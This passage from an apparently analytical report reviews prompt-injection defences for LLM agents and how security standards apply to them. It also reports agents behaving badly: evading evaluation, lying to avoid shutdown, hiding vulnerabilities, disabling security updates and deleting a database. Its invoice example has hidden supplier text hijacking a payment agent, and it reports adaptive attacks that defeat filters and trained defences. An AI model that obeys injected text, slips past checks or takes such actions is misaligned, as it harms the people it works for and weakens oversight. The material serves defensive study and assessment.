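Developers often test a model-side defence against a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen for each. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and revised them. In some cases the team trained an LLM to write the attacks. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

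Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The table shows the success rates after the attackers adapted.

| Approach | Defence | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
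| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that reveals hijacking | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

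Filters fail partly because many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a normal step in the user's own task. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail.

These rates are close to a worst case. The automated attacker could see the filters' confidence scores and had plenty of computing power, and the models are now old. But the contest's participants, who had less information, collectively succeeded in all of a selection of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, though combining several didn't stop theirs.

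*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, finds similar weaknesses. On everyday tasks with GPT-4o-mini, its attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time with no defence, 87.5% with PromptGuard and 83.0% with Spotlighting. PIGuard cut the rate to 19.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 40% to 5%. A buyer who sees only the attack success rate could think a filter is good when it stops the agent from working.

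Training has improved a lot since the 2025 study, as Gemini 4 Argon's results suggest, but persistent attackers still get through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Such training should prevent many incidents, but it doesn't limit the damage from the rest.

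### Checks that don't depend on the model

A permission check outside the model is an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. It compares each request with a set of rules, then forwards or refuses the request. Security engineers have called such a program a reference monitor since the 1970s. They require that every request passes through it, that nobody can tamper with it and that it is small enough to verify.

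Progent is an open-source check of this kind. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo environment from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a small open-weight model and added an attack written specifically for Progent.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
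| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. The result is therefore weak evidence that Progent withstands a serious attacker. The testers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, and the study has not been peer reviewed. On banking tasks, Progent cut successful attacks from 19.0% to 1.9% with no loss of completed work, but on Slack tasks, completion fell by more than half.

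Progent lets an LLM write its rules and loosen them during a task, so part of the check still depends on a model that an attacker can try to manipulate. A company that wants a fixed limit on payments should write that rule itself.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only what the operator has put there. A research agent might use a browser with no saved logins, so a hijacker would find no accounts to misuse. A network allow-list restricts the agent to named addresses, which stops it from sending data directly to an attacker's server. Data can still leave through a permitted site that forwards or publishes what it receives. Isolation can also fail, as it did before the Hugging Face breach.

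### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read outside text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and proposes an extension. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to find the supplier's email address in invoice 4471 and send the company's payment terms there.

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request but no outside documents. It writes a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the address, send the terms to it.
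2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for an email address. Hidden text can make this model return the attacker's address. It can't add a payment to the program, because the planning model never sees the invoice.
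4. The address inherits the invoice's tag.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, a piece of code that examines the request and the tags on its values. If the policy accepts only addresses from the company's own supplier register, it refuses. A milder policy could ask the clerk to confirm.

The last step is necessary because using two models doesn't by itself stop the attacker from changing the address.

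*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee for a formal version of this design: changing data labelled as untrusted can't change any value that the checks accept as trusted. The payment terms in the email stay the same whatever the supplier writes in the invoice. The guarantee depends on correct labels and sensible policies. If the clerk pastes the supplier's text into her own request, CaMeL treats it as hers. A working system can also contain bugs that a formal model lacks, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists machine-checked proofs among the work still to do.

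According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The seven-point drop is about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent completed, and CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Completion rates under attack are only approximate because some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the task needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an injection that replaces the details of a bill the agent is supposed to pay.

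The benchmark may not measure a larger drawback of CaMeL. The planning model writes its program before the invoice is read, so the program would have to allow for a possible amendment to the contract. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and its planner also has to write the branches and loops in advance.

### What CaMeL leaves open

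CaMeL isn't designed to stop outside text from corrupting an answer. A summary of a poisoned contract can still give the wrong hourly rate, and the clerk may act on it. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, in which a program's behaviour reveals private data. In one, the attacker triggers an error that reveals the data. Poisoned tool descriptions are probably a problem too, since the planning model has to know what the tools do.

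Some tasks require an agent to choose its action based on outside text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone requests one by email. In these cases, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action.

Another weakness is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a company requires its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL may detect that the plan lacks this approval only at the last step of a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* checks the possible paths through the program before the program runs and sends any path that breaks the rule back to the planning model for repair. Because it simplifies loops, it can reject some safe plans. An auditor could also check the plan and the rule before the agent acts, since both are documents.

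### The Rule of Two and an email assistant

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler design test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, either by a person or through another reliable check. The three properties are similar to the three conditions that made EchoLeak possible, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file.

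Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads, summarises and answers email. If the assistant has all three properties, a spam message could get it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property blocks the attack, but the three options have very different drawbacks.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | It processes email only from trusted senders | It can't help with other mail, and an attacker may take over a trusted sender's account |
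| B | It runs in a test environment without private data | It can't do the job |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Someone has to read the drafts |

For most office inboxes, only the last option is practical. The designer also has to block less obvious ways of communicating, such as loading an image from an address the assistant composed.

A new session is a fresh start only if its context window is clean. An assistant that loads stored notes may also load text from last month's spam, so designers should treat memory as untrusted input if outside text can get into it.

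The rule deals only with prompt injection, and Meta warns that it doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a coding agent with properties B and C, which changes production systems but reads only trusted data. But a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database without any hostile text prompting it to.

### When a person approves

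CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on human approval when a task requires the risky combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judge such requests. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden text makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

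| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

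More information seems to have helped a lot. The further gain from organising it could be chance, since the estimated difference between the last two rows ranged from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would see, and people who rarely see one may be less alert.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For another group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

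Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who reviewed every action allowed. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 40%. That is still a poor result for a last line of defence, since the remaining actions included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

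Neither experiment followed people through a working day, so they don't measure how judgement changes after many requests. The evidence for approval fatigue among people who use agents is indirect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting people choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

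The time required makes fatigue plausible. At 300 requests a day, the short prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues would take about 80 minutes, and the consequence summaries about two and three-quarter hours. If a company won't pay for that time, its staff will probably click through the requests quickly.

But people who see fewer prompts aren't necessarily more careful. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, a higher share than either of the other groups. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their own rules determined which actions they saw.

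Human approval is most useful for rare, consequential actions where the request itself reveals the problem, such as a payment to a new bank account. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses dangerous actions by rule, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes approval of a whole plan in one decision in its survey of approval methods. If software can detect a violation, it should refuse the action without asking anyone. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, an automatic gate that tracked where data came from cut completed unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

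### What an assessor can verify

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for deciding whether software can enforce a rule while an agent runs:

- Can the system observe the action before or as it happens?
- Is the rule precise enough to apply automatically?
- Is there time to intervene?
- Can someone reconstruct afterwards what happened?

The €20,000 limit passes all four. A rule that the agent must treat suppliers fairly isn't precise enough, so a person has to judge whether the agent complied.

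An assessor can test a limit enforced outside the model without fooling the model. She replaces the model with a script that requests a payment of €20,001 and checks whether it goes through. The result should be the same every time. For a model-side defence, she can only estimate how often attacks succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attacks would all fail would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 fail, that is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1% for attacks of that type, but little evidence about attacks that nobody tried.

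| Defence | Configuration and logs show | Repeatable test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and instruction hierarchy | The model's version and its standing instructions | Many attacks, including adaptive ones | Resistance to new attacks |
| Injection filter | Whether it was on, and what it flagged | The same attacks, plus honest documents | What it missed |
| Permission check | The rules and every decision | A script that requests forbidden actions | Whether the rules suit the job |
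| CaMeL | Plans, tags and policies | Poisoned documents that try to change a protected value | Side channels and wrong labels |
| Rule of Two | Data sources, permissions and tools | An attempt to use the missing property | Input wrongly treated as trusted |
| Sandbox and network limits | Permitted addresses and blocked connections | Attempts to connect elsewhere | Unknown flaws in the sandbox |
| Human approval | Who approved what, and how quickly | Harmless fake requests that staff should refuse | Attention on an ordinary busy day |

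An assessor should also ask whether any part of a permission check uses an LLM. Yan built a system that uses one to sort tools into categories, such as those that delete or send something, so that a user's rules can apply to them. The model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly and gave five of them inconsistent action labels. In a simulation, 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked got past it. The same audit of such a check could therefore give different results on different days.

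### Why a passed test expires

A test result applies only to the system as the assessor tested it. A new model version can respond differently to the same injection, and so can the old version after someone edits its standing instructions. Nobody can reliably predict from the wording of an edit which attacks it will affect, so the assessor has to run the attack tests again.

Adding a tool can undermine a sound design. If an email assistant that could only write drafts gets a tool for sending them, it goes from having two of Meta's three properties to having all three. A new refund tool may bypass a payment limit set for another tool, unless the permission check refuses everything it has no rule for. If a tool runs on a remote server, it may change without the company knowing.

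New attacks can also make a test result out of date, even if the company changes nothing. In *AutoDojo*'s tests on GitHub tasks with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every attack in the fixed set but let through 11.7% of the newly generated ones.

An audit report therefore needs to record the date, the attacks used, the model version, the standing instructions, the permission rules and the full list of tools with their descriptions. It should also list which tests to repeat after each kind of change. If the company switches to a new model, the assessor has to repeat the attack tests, but her script test of the €20,000 limit remains valid because it didn't involve the model. If the company adds a second payment tool, she has to repeat both.

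## Do the established AI and security standards cover agents?

An assessor can check the invoice agent's €20,000 limit with a short script, but she probably won't unless a standard, a contract or a law gives her a reason. In a large organisation, the standards likely to do so are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the certifiable AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Their main texts date from 2020 to 2023, before companies made much use of LLM agents.

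### What an assessor would ask for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises its four functions. Under Govern, an organisation builds a culture of risk management. Under Map, it identifies a system's context and risks. Under Measure, it assesses and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it ranks them and acts on them. NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome, such as having an inventory of AI systems.

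The framework sets no pass mark, so a company that tried ten injection attacks and one that tried ten thousand can both show that they evaluated their agent's security.

In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative AI, usually called the generative AI profile (NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024)). *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. One area is information security, where NIST describes indirect prompt injection.

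ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for a management system, the set of policies and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must name who is responsible, assess risks, assess the effects of its AI systems on people, run internal audits and correct what they find. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and why it leaves any out. The organisation also defines the scope of the management system, so a company can hold a valid certificate that doesn't cover the invoice agent. A customer should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

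| Source of the requirement | What it calls for | What an assessor could ask for about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Govern 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems | The agent's entry, with its owner |
| AI RMF, Map 3.5 | Defined and documented human oversight | The list of payments that a person must approve |
| AI RMF, Measure 2.7 | An evaluation of security and resilience | Results of the latest attack tests |
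| AI RMF, Manage 2.4 | A way to disengage or deactivate the system | The record of a drill in which someone switched the agent off |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.2 | An AI risk assessment | An entry for hostile text in invoices |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.8 | Event logs | A log of the agent's tool calls |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.10.3 | Oversight of suppliers | The checks on whoever runs each MCP server |

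The right-hand column is an interpretation. Neither document explicitly calls for a log of tool calls, and an auditor who has never examined an agent might accept a log of user logins instead.

SP 800-53 is far more detailed, with more than 1,000 controls and optional enhancements in 20 families. Many contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as which actions require proof of who took them. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Assessors follow a companion guide to examine documents, interview staff and test the system.

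The two AI documents looked likely to gain more legal force in the US under Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the original act recognised both documents as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets a company answer an accusation by showing what it did right.

NIST is revising the AI RMF. It reports in a notice on the online edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023) that the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those deletions wouldn't change how the framework applies to agents.

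### The claim that the frameworks never mention agents

The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that a search for "agent" in the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act returns no results. Its post first appeared on the site of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and so benefits if buyers think the existing frameworks are inadequate.

Resilient Cyber's count may be right for the AI RMF. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how eleven laws and frameworks describe agents, found that the AI RMF has no separate definition of agentic AI. But Resilient Cyber is wrong to claim that none of the three documents acknowledges AI that takes actions or makes decisions. The AI RMF's definition of an AI system, quoted in the survey, includes systems that generate "decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The survey also quotes a passage on arrangements between people and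 AI that range from "fully autonomous to fully manual".

The charge that established standards don't cover agents is even easier to answer for ISO/IEC 42001, because it takes its vocabulary from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The first term in that standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is "AI agent". The definition covers any automated entity that perceives its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve its goals. The standard also has clauses headed "Agent" and "Action". *Agentic AI*, from oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, applies this definition to current systems built on foundation models.

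However, the definition does little to protect anyone, because it is broad enough to cover a robot vacuum cleaner and the standard is a vocabulary, with no controls. Some of the standard's other terms could mislead a buyer. In ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The invoice agent chooses its own steps, but the clerk sets its goal, so it isn't autonomous in this sense. Its vendor will almost certainly advertise it as autonomous anyway.

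Searching a standard for the word "agent" is a poor way to tell whether it covers AI agents. The generative AI profile uses "agents" to mean dangerous substances in its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and in SP 800-53 an "agent" can be a person who carries out a penetration test. But the profile's passage on indirect prompt injection is highly relevant to AI agents, and SP 800-53 applies least privilege to "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", which includes AI agents.

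A better test is to take a control and see whether it would stop a particular failure.

### Six controls applied to the invoice agent

| SP 800-53 control | What it presupposes | Where the agent breaks this | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6): users and processes get only the access their tasks need | Someone can work out in advance what a task needs | Nobody foresaw the search for a contract amendment | Blocking what the task never needs, such as payroll, and granting the rest temporarily |
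| Information flow (AC-4): data moves only along approved routes | The system can tell what the data is and where it came from | A supplier's text and confidential contracts mix in one context window, and the model's output has no label for its source | Network allow-lists, and labels that a program outside the model keeps track of |
| Service identification (IA-9): services identify and authenticate themselves before communicating | A service with a verified identity behaves as its owner intends | Hidden text can steer the agent without changing its identity | Rejecting impostor servers and unknown agents |
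| Non-repudiation (AU-10): there is irrefutable evidence of who, or whose process, took an action | The person behind the process meant it to act | The evidence ties a payment to the clerk's agent, though she never asked for that payment | Signed requests that name both agent and clerk, and a saved copy of the context window |
| Input validation (SI-10): the system checks that inputs are valid | Valid input has a known form, and harmful input departs from it | A hidden instruction is a perfectly ordinary sentence | Checking the amount and bank account in the agent's tool request |
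| Change control (CM-3): someone reviews and approves changes before they take effect | Changes pass through the organisation's own release process | A supplier can rewrite a remote tool's description, and the agent can save a false note | Fixed package versions, hashes of tool descriptions, and new tests after a model change |

AC-6 and CM-3 are the controls that suit agents best. Both take more work to apply with an agent, since somebody has to handle requests for extra access and keep copies of tool descriptions, but the purpose of each control stays the same.

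SI-10 fits agents least well. One of its optional enhancements requires organisations to prevent injections of untrusted data, and NIST suggests doing this with parameterised interfaces, the method used to stop SQL injection. An LLM's context window has no such interface, so a company whose agent reads suppliers' text can't fully meet this enhancement.

SI-10 lets each organisation specify which inputs it covers. A company could list the fields of its web forms, leave out the agent's context window and pass the assessment, although an assessor should object to that list. The check is more useful where the agent's output enters another system. The payment program can require a number for the amount and an account from the company's supplier register, and reject everything else. It would still accept a false invoice for €900 from a registered supplier, because the amount and the account are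 both valid.

AC-4 covers agents better than the catalogue's critics suggest. One of its enhancements has organisations attach security attributes to information and to its source and destination, and use those attributes to decide where the information may flow. CaMeL's interpreter does roughly this when it tags an invoice with its origin and checks the tag before sending an email. The enhancement is much older than LLM agents, but few office systems label data this finely, so a company would have to build most of what it needs to apply it.

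Another gap is that IA-9, the control closest to requiring a separate identity for each agent, isn't in any of the three baselines, and AU-10 is only in the high-impact one. A company can therefore apply the moderate baseline in full without considering either control. Someone who knows that the system contains an agent has to decide to add them.

### What the gap scores measure

Several researchers have tried to measure how much AI standards leave out. The most elaborate attempt is *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025). Five researchers read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, implemented as written, could weaken security. They found 136 concerns,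 and four industry experts reviewed some of them.

The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two to get a risk score. They also used the two ratings to sort concerns into low, medium, high and extremely high risk. The study's best-known result is that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks".

The formula behind that figure counts every concern that the researchers rated high or extremely high as "unaddressed". They didn't check whether another part of the framework dealt with it. They also left out the threats that a framework handles well, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the total risk it misses.

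The published percentages don't match the paper's own counts either.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Share the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

One table in the paper swaps the risk counts for the AI RMF and ALTAI, so the counts here follow the paper's text. The recalculated figures for the three documents are almost equal, and they give little support to the finding that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap.

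The researchers also assigned every concern to a root cause, such as an ambiguous specification, and calculated each cause's share of the total risk. These shares always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. The average was 0.25 for the AI RMF and the ICO toolkit, whose concerns fell under four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, whose concerns fell under three. The researchers treated ALTAI's higher value as a warning sign, but it only reflects the smaller number of causes.

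The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to measure exposure to attack. For each cause c, it multiplies the share of concerns by the share of risk, and then adds up the results:

AVPI = Σ (concerns with cause c ÷ all concerns) × (risk from cause c ÷ total risk)

This score is high when most concerns have the same cause, regardless of how many concerns there are or how bad they are. A framework with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the maximum. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns, without using any risk scores, gives exactly the published values: 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the ICO toolkit and 0.29 for the AI RMF. Madhavan and colleagues repeated the headline figures when they revised the paper in July 2025.

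The researchers' analysis of the documents is more useful than the scores they gave them. They agreed closely on what counted as a concern, and some of their examples are good. The AI RMF material uses terms such as "acceptable limits" without defining them, so an assessor can't fail a company for exceeding those limits. It also calls for "regular tracking" without giving a frequency or method. The researchers fairly acknowledge that organisations often use these documents as security guides even though they were written for other purposes.

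None of these findings is specifically about agents. The study ran from May 2023 to May 2024, and its examples include a chatbot, a grading algorithm and conventional data breaches. It also covers each document on its own, whereas a bank that uses the AI RMF will normally have separate security controls too.

Koch and Wellbrock rate eight ISO and NIST documents as a group, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, on a scale of low, medium and high. They rate the group low for controlling actions while a system runs and medium for producing evidence afterwards, and they describe these ratings as illustrative. They didn't include SP 800-53, NIST's most specific document on access and logging, so the low rating is a fair assessment of AI governance standards but not of security standards in general.

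### Existing frameworks or separate standards?

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) want organisations to handle agents within the security frameworks they already have. Critics reply that those frameworks are too general to control what an agent does from moment to moment.

A good deal of evidence supports the agencies' position. Many of the failures in real incidents were ordinary. The token that PocketOS's agent found violated AC-6 because it gave access to far more than one job required, and keeping the backups with the live data went against long-standing advice to store them separately. A company that had applied those controls to its cloud accounts would have been much safer, even if its security team knew nothing about AI agents. Established controls also come with trained assessors, software and budgets. A separate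 regime for agents could leave one team managing the agent and another managing the account it uses, with neither seeing the whole risk.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a method for choosing and assessing security controls for AI systems, builds on NIST's standards and MITRE's own catalogue of attacks on AI. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* goes further and claims that the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 already provide the structure needed. It recommends giving each agent an owner, a limited scope and a retirement date, and treating an agent that can start transactions like a highly privileged user.

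The article's advice is sensible, but its most useful parts go well beyond the two documents. It recommends permissions that administrators can revoke in real time and credentials that expire quickly. Those ideas come from identity management, and the article itself describes them as familiar controls. A company working only from the AI RMF could reasonably settle for a quarterly review of permissions.

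Koch and Wellbrock argue that governance standards define duties but do not specify where a system should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call or what evidence it must keep to replay a disputed action. They call this the "governance-to-action closure gap".

Two companies could promise human approval for payments above €20,000. The first puts the rule in its agent's standing instructions, and the second builds it into the payment system. Both can produce a policy, a risk assessment and a named owner, and both might get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If hidden text from a supplier then causes the model to attempt a €50,000 payment, only the second company's rule will reliably stop it.

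Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, add that the AI RMF's functions lack operational metrics for resistance to prompt injection or safe use of tools. They also complain that organisations certify a system once and then assume its behaviour stays the same. This criticism is less fair to the documents, since the AI RMF covers a system's whole life and ISO/IEC 42001 requires repeated audits. But yearly audits are slow when a tool description can change overnight. Khan and her colleagues work at IBM and are proposing their own framework.

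Osmond and Jego go further, arguing that the testing the AI RMF relies on does not work for agents, because it compares a fixed output with a known answer and the steps an agent takes can vary between runs. This is too pessimistic, because an assessor can estimate how often attacks succeed and test whether a payment limit holds without following every path the agent could take.

Some critics, including Trout, Koyejo and colleagues in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), want prescriptive standards for AI agents instead. They cite the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They suggest that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and perhaps refuse to cover those who have passed none. This would give companies a financial reason to follow standards they are otherwise free to ignore.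 Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in such a market, though his co-authors include academics and staff from AI developers.

Prescriptive standards can quickly go out of date. By the group's own figures, the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, and standards bodies work much more slowly than that. A standard that had required one of the popular injection filters in early 2025 would have made companies buy a product that adaptive attackers defeated more than 90% of the time. A requirement to enforce payment limits outside the model would have stayed useful for much longer. If standards for agents become more specific, they should specify where a check must be placed and what it must be able to block, and leave the choice of product to companies.

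SP 800-53 shows that this is possible within an existing catalogue. Its control AC-25 calls for a reference monitor, a tamper-proof permission check that every request has to pass. An enhancement to control AC-3 requires two people to authorise chosen actions. Together they would cover most of what the second company did with its €20,000 rule. But neither is in any baseline, so a company has to know that it needs them.

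A separate standard seems unnecessary for these controls. Someone still has to select them for agents and specify the details they leave open, for example by stating that the reference monitor must see every tool call. NIST plans overlays that would do this, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* mentions a community proposal for an agent profile of the AI RMF.

The critics have a better case on SI-10 and AU-10, because no choice of values makes those controls work as intended. A company can list every document its agent reads as an input under SI-10 and still have no dependable way to recognise a hostile sentence. Under AU-10, it can sign every request and still not know whether the clerk or the supplier was behind a payment. Both controls need new text for agents. SI-10 could require systems to treat whatever a model generates after reading outside text as untrusted until a separate program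 has checked it. AU-10 could require a record of which documents were in the context window when the agent made the request. That record could help investigators find the invoice that caused the payment, though it wouldn't prove what the clerk wanted.

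## What have standards bodies and security agencies written for agents?

Controls such as SI-10 and AU-10 need new text for agents, and NIST has a project that could supply it, but progress has been slow. The most detailed official advice so far is probably *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published this guide in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA from the US, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. The guide is voluntary and was written for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

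### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes.

| Class | What can go wrong | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker steals its keys | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The company adds unvetted components, checks permissions only at start-up or separates its systems poorly | A support agent keeps using a stored "allow" decision |
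| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misleads people or obeys an attacker | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates, because they require reboots |
| Structural | Errors and malicious text spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system is overloaded |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the split logs don't show which one erred |

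The classes overlap a good deal. The agencies class the update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider as a behaviour risk, although it did only what its permissions allowed and they treat the same pattern elsewhere in the guide as a privilege risk. The classes therefore work better as a checklist than for dividing responsibility. If a company gave privilege risks to one team and behaviour risks to another, each might assume the other was dealing with the update agent.

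The behaviour class includes harm that an agent can cause without an attacker. The agencies warn that an agent may act differently when it is being evaluated, give false information to avoid a shutdown, or hide a vulnerability it has found. They don't estimate how often any of this happens, so a company can't use the guide to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

On accountability, they point out that more logging doesn't always help. An agent can respond to the same request with different actions on different days, and its logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. Tools may also run outside the system that monitors the agent. The log could then show that the invoice agent called a currency converter, but not what the converter did with the data.

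### More than 100 recommendations

The guide contains more than 100 recommended practices for four stages of an agent's life. The practices for the first two stages are mainly for developers, and those for the last two are mainly for vendors and operators. The table lists some of the main recommendations, with an interpretation of how well an assessor might be able to judge the invoice agent against them.

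| Stage | Main recommendations | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent, points where people can intervene, several layers of controls | An agent missing from the company's register gets no access | Whether an instruction hierarchy keeps the agent to its priorities |
| Development | Adversarial testing, a way to return to an earlier version, a list of approved tools and versions | A tool that isn't on the list won't run | Whether the system interprets a request correctly before acting |
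| Deployment | Threat modelling, access that grows in phases, isolation of high-risk agents | The agent can't write to its own logs | Whether the agent stops and asks whenever a situation is uncertain |
| Operation | Continuous monitoring, human approval of high-impact actions, a fresh permission check for each request | A request to delete logs waits for a person | Whether monitoring would notice that the agent's goal had drifted |

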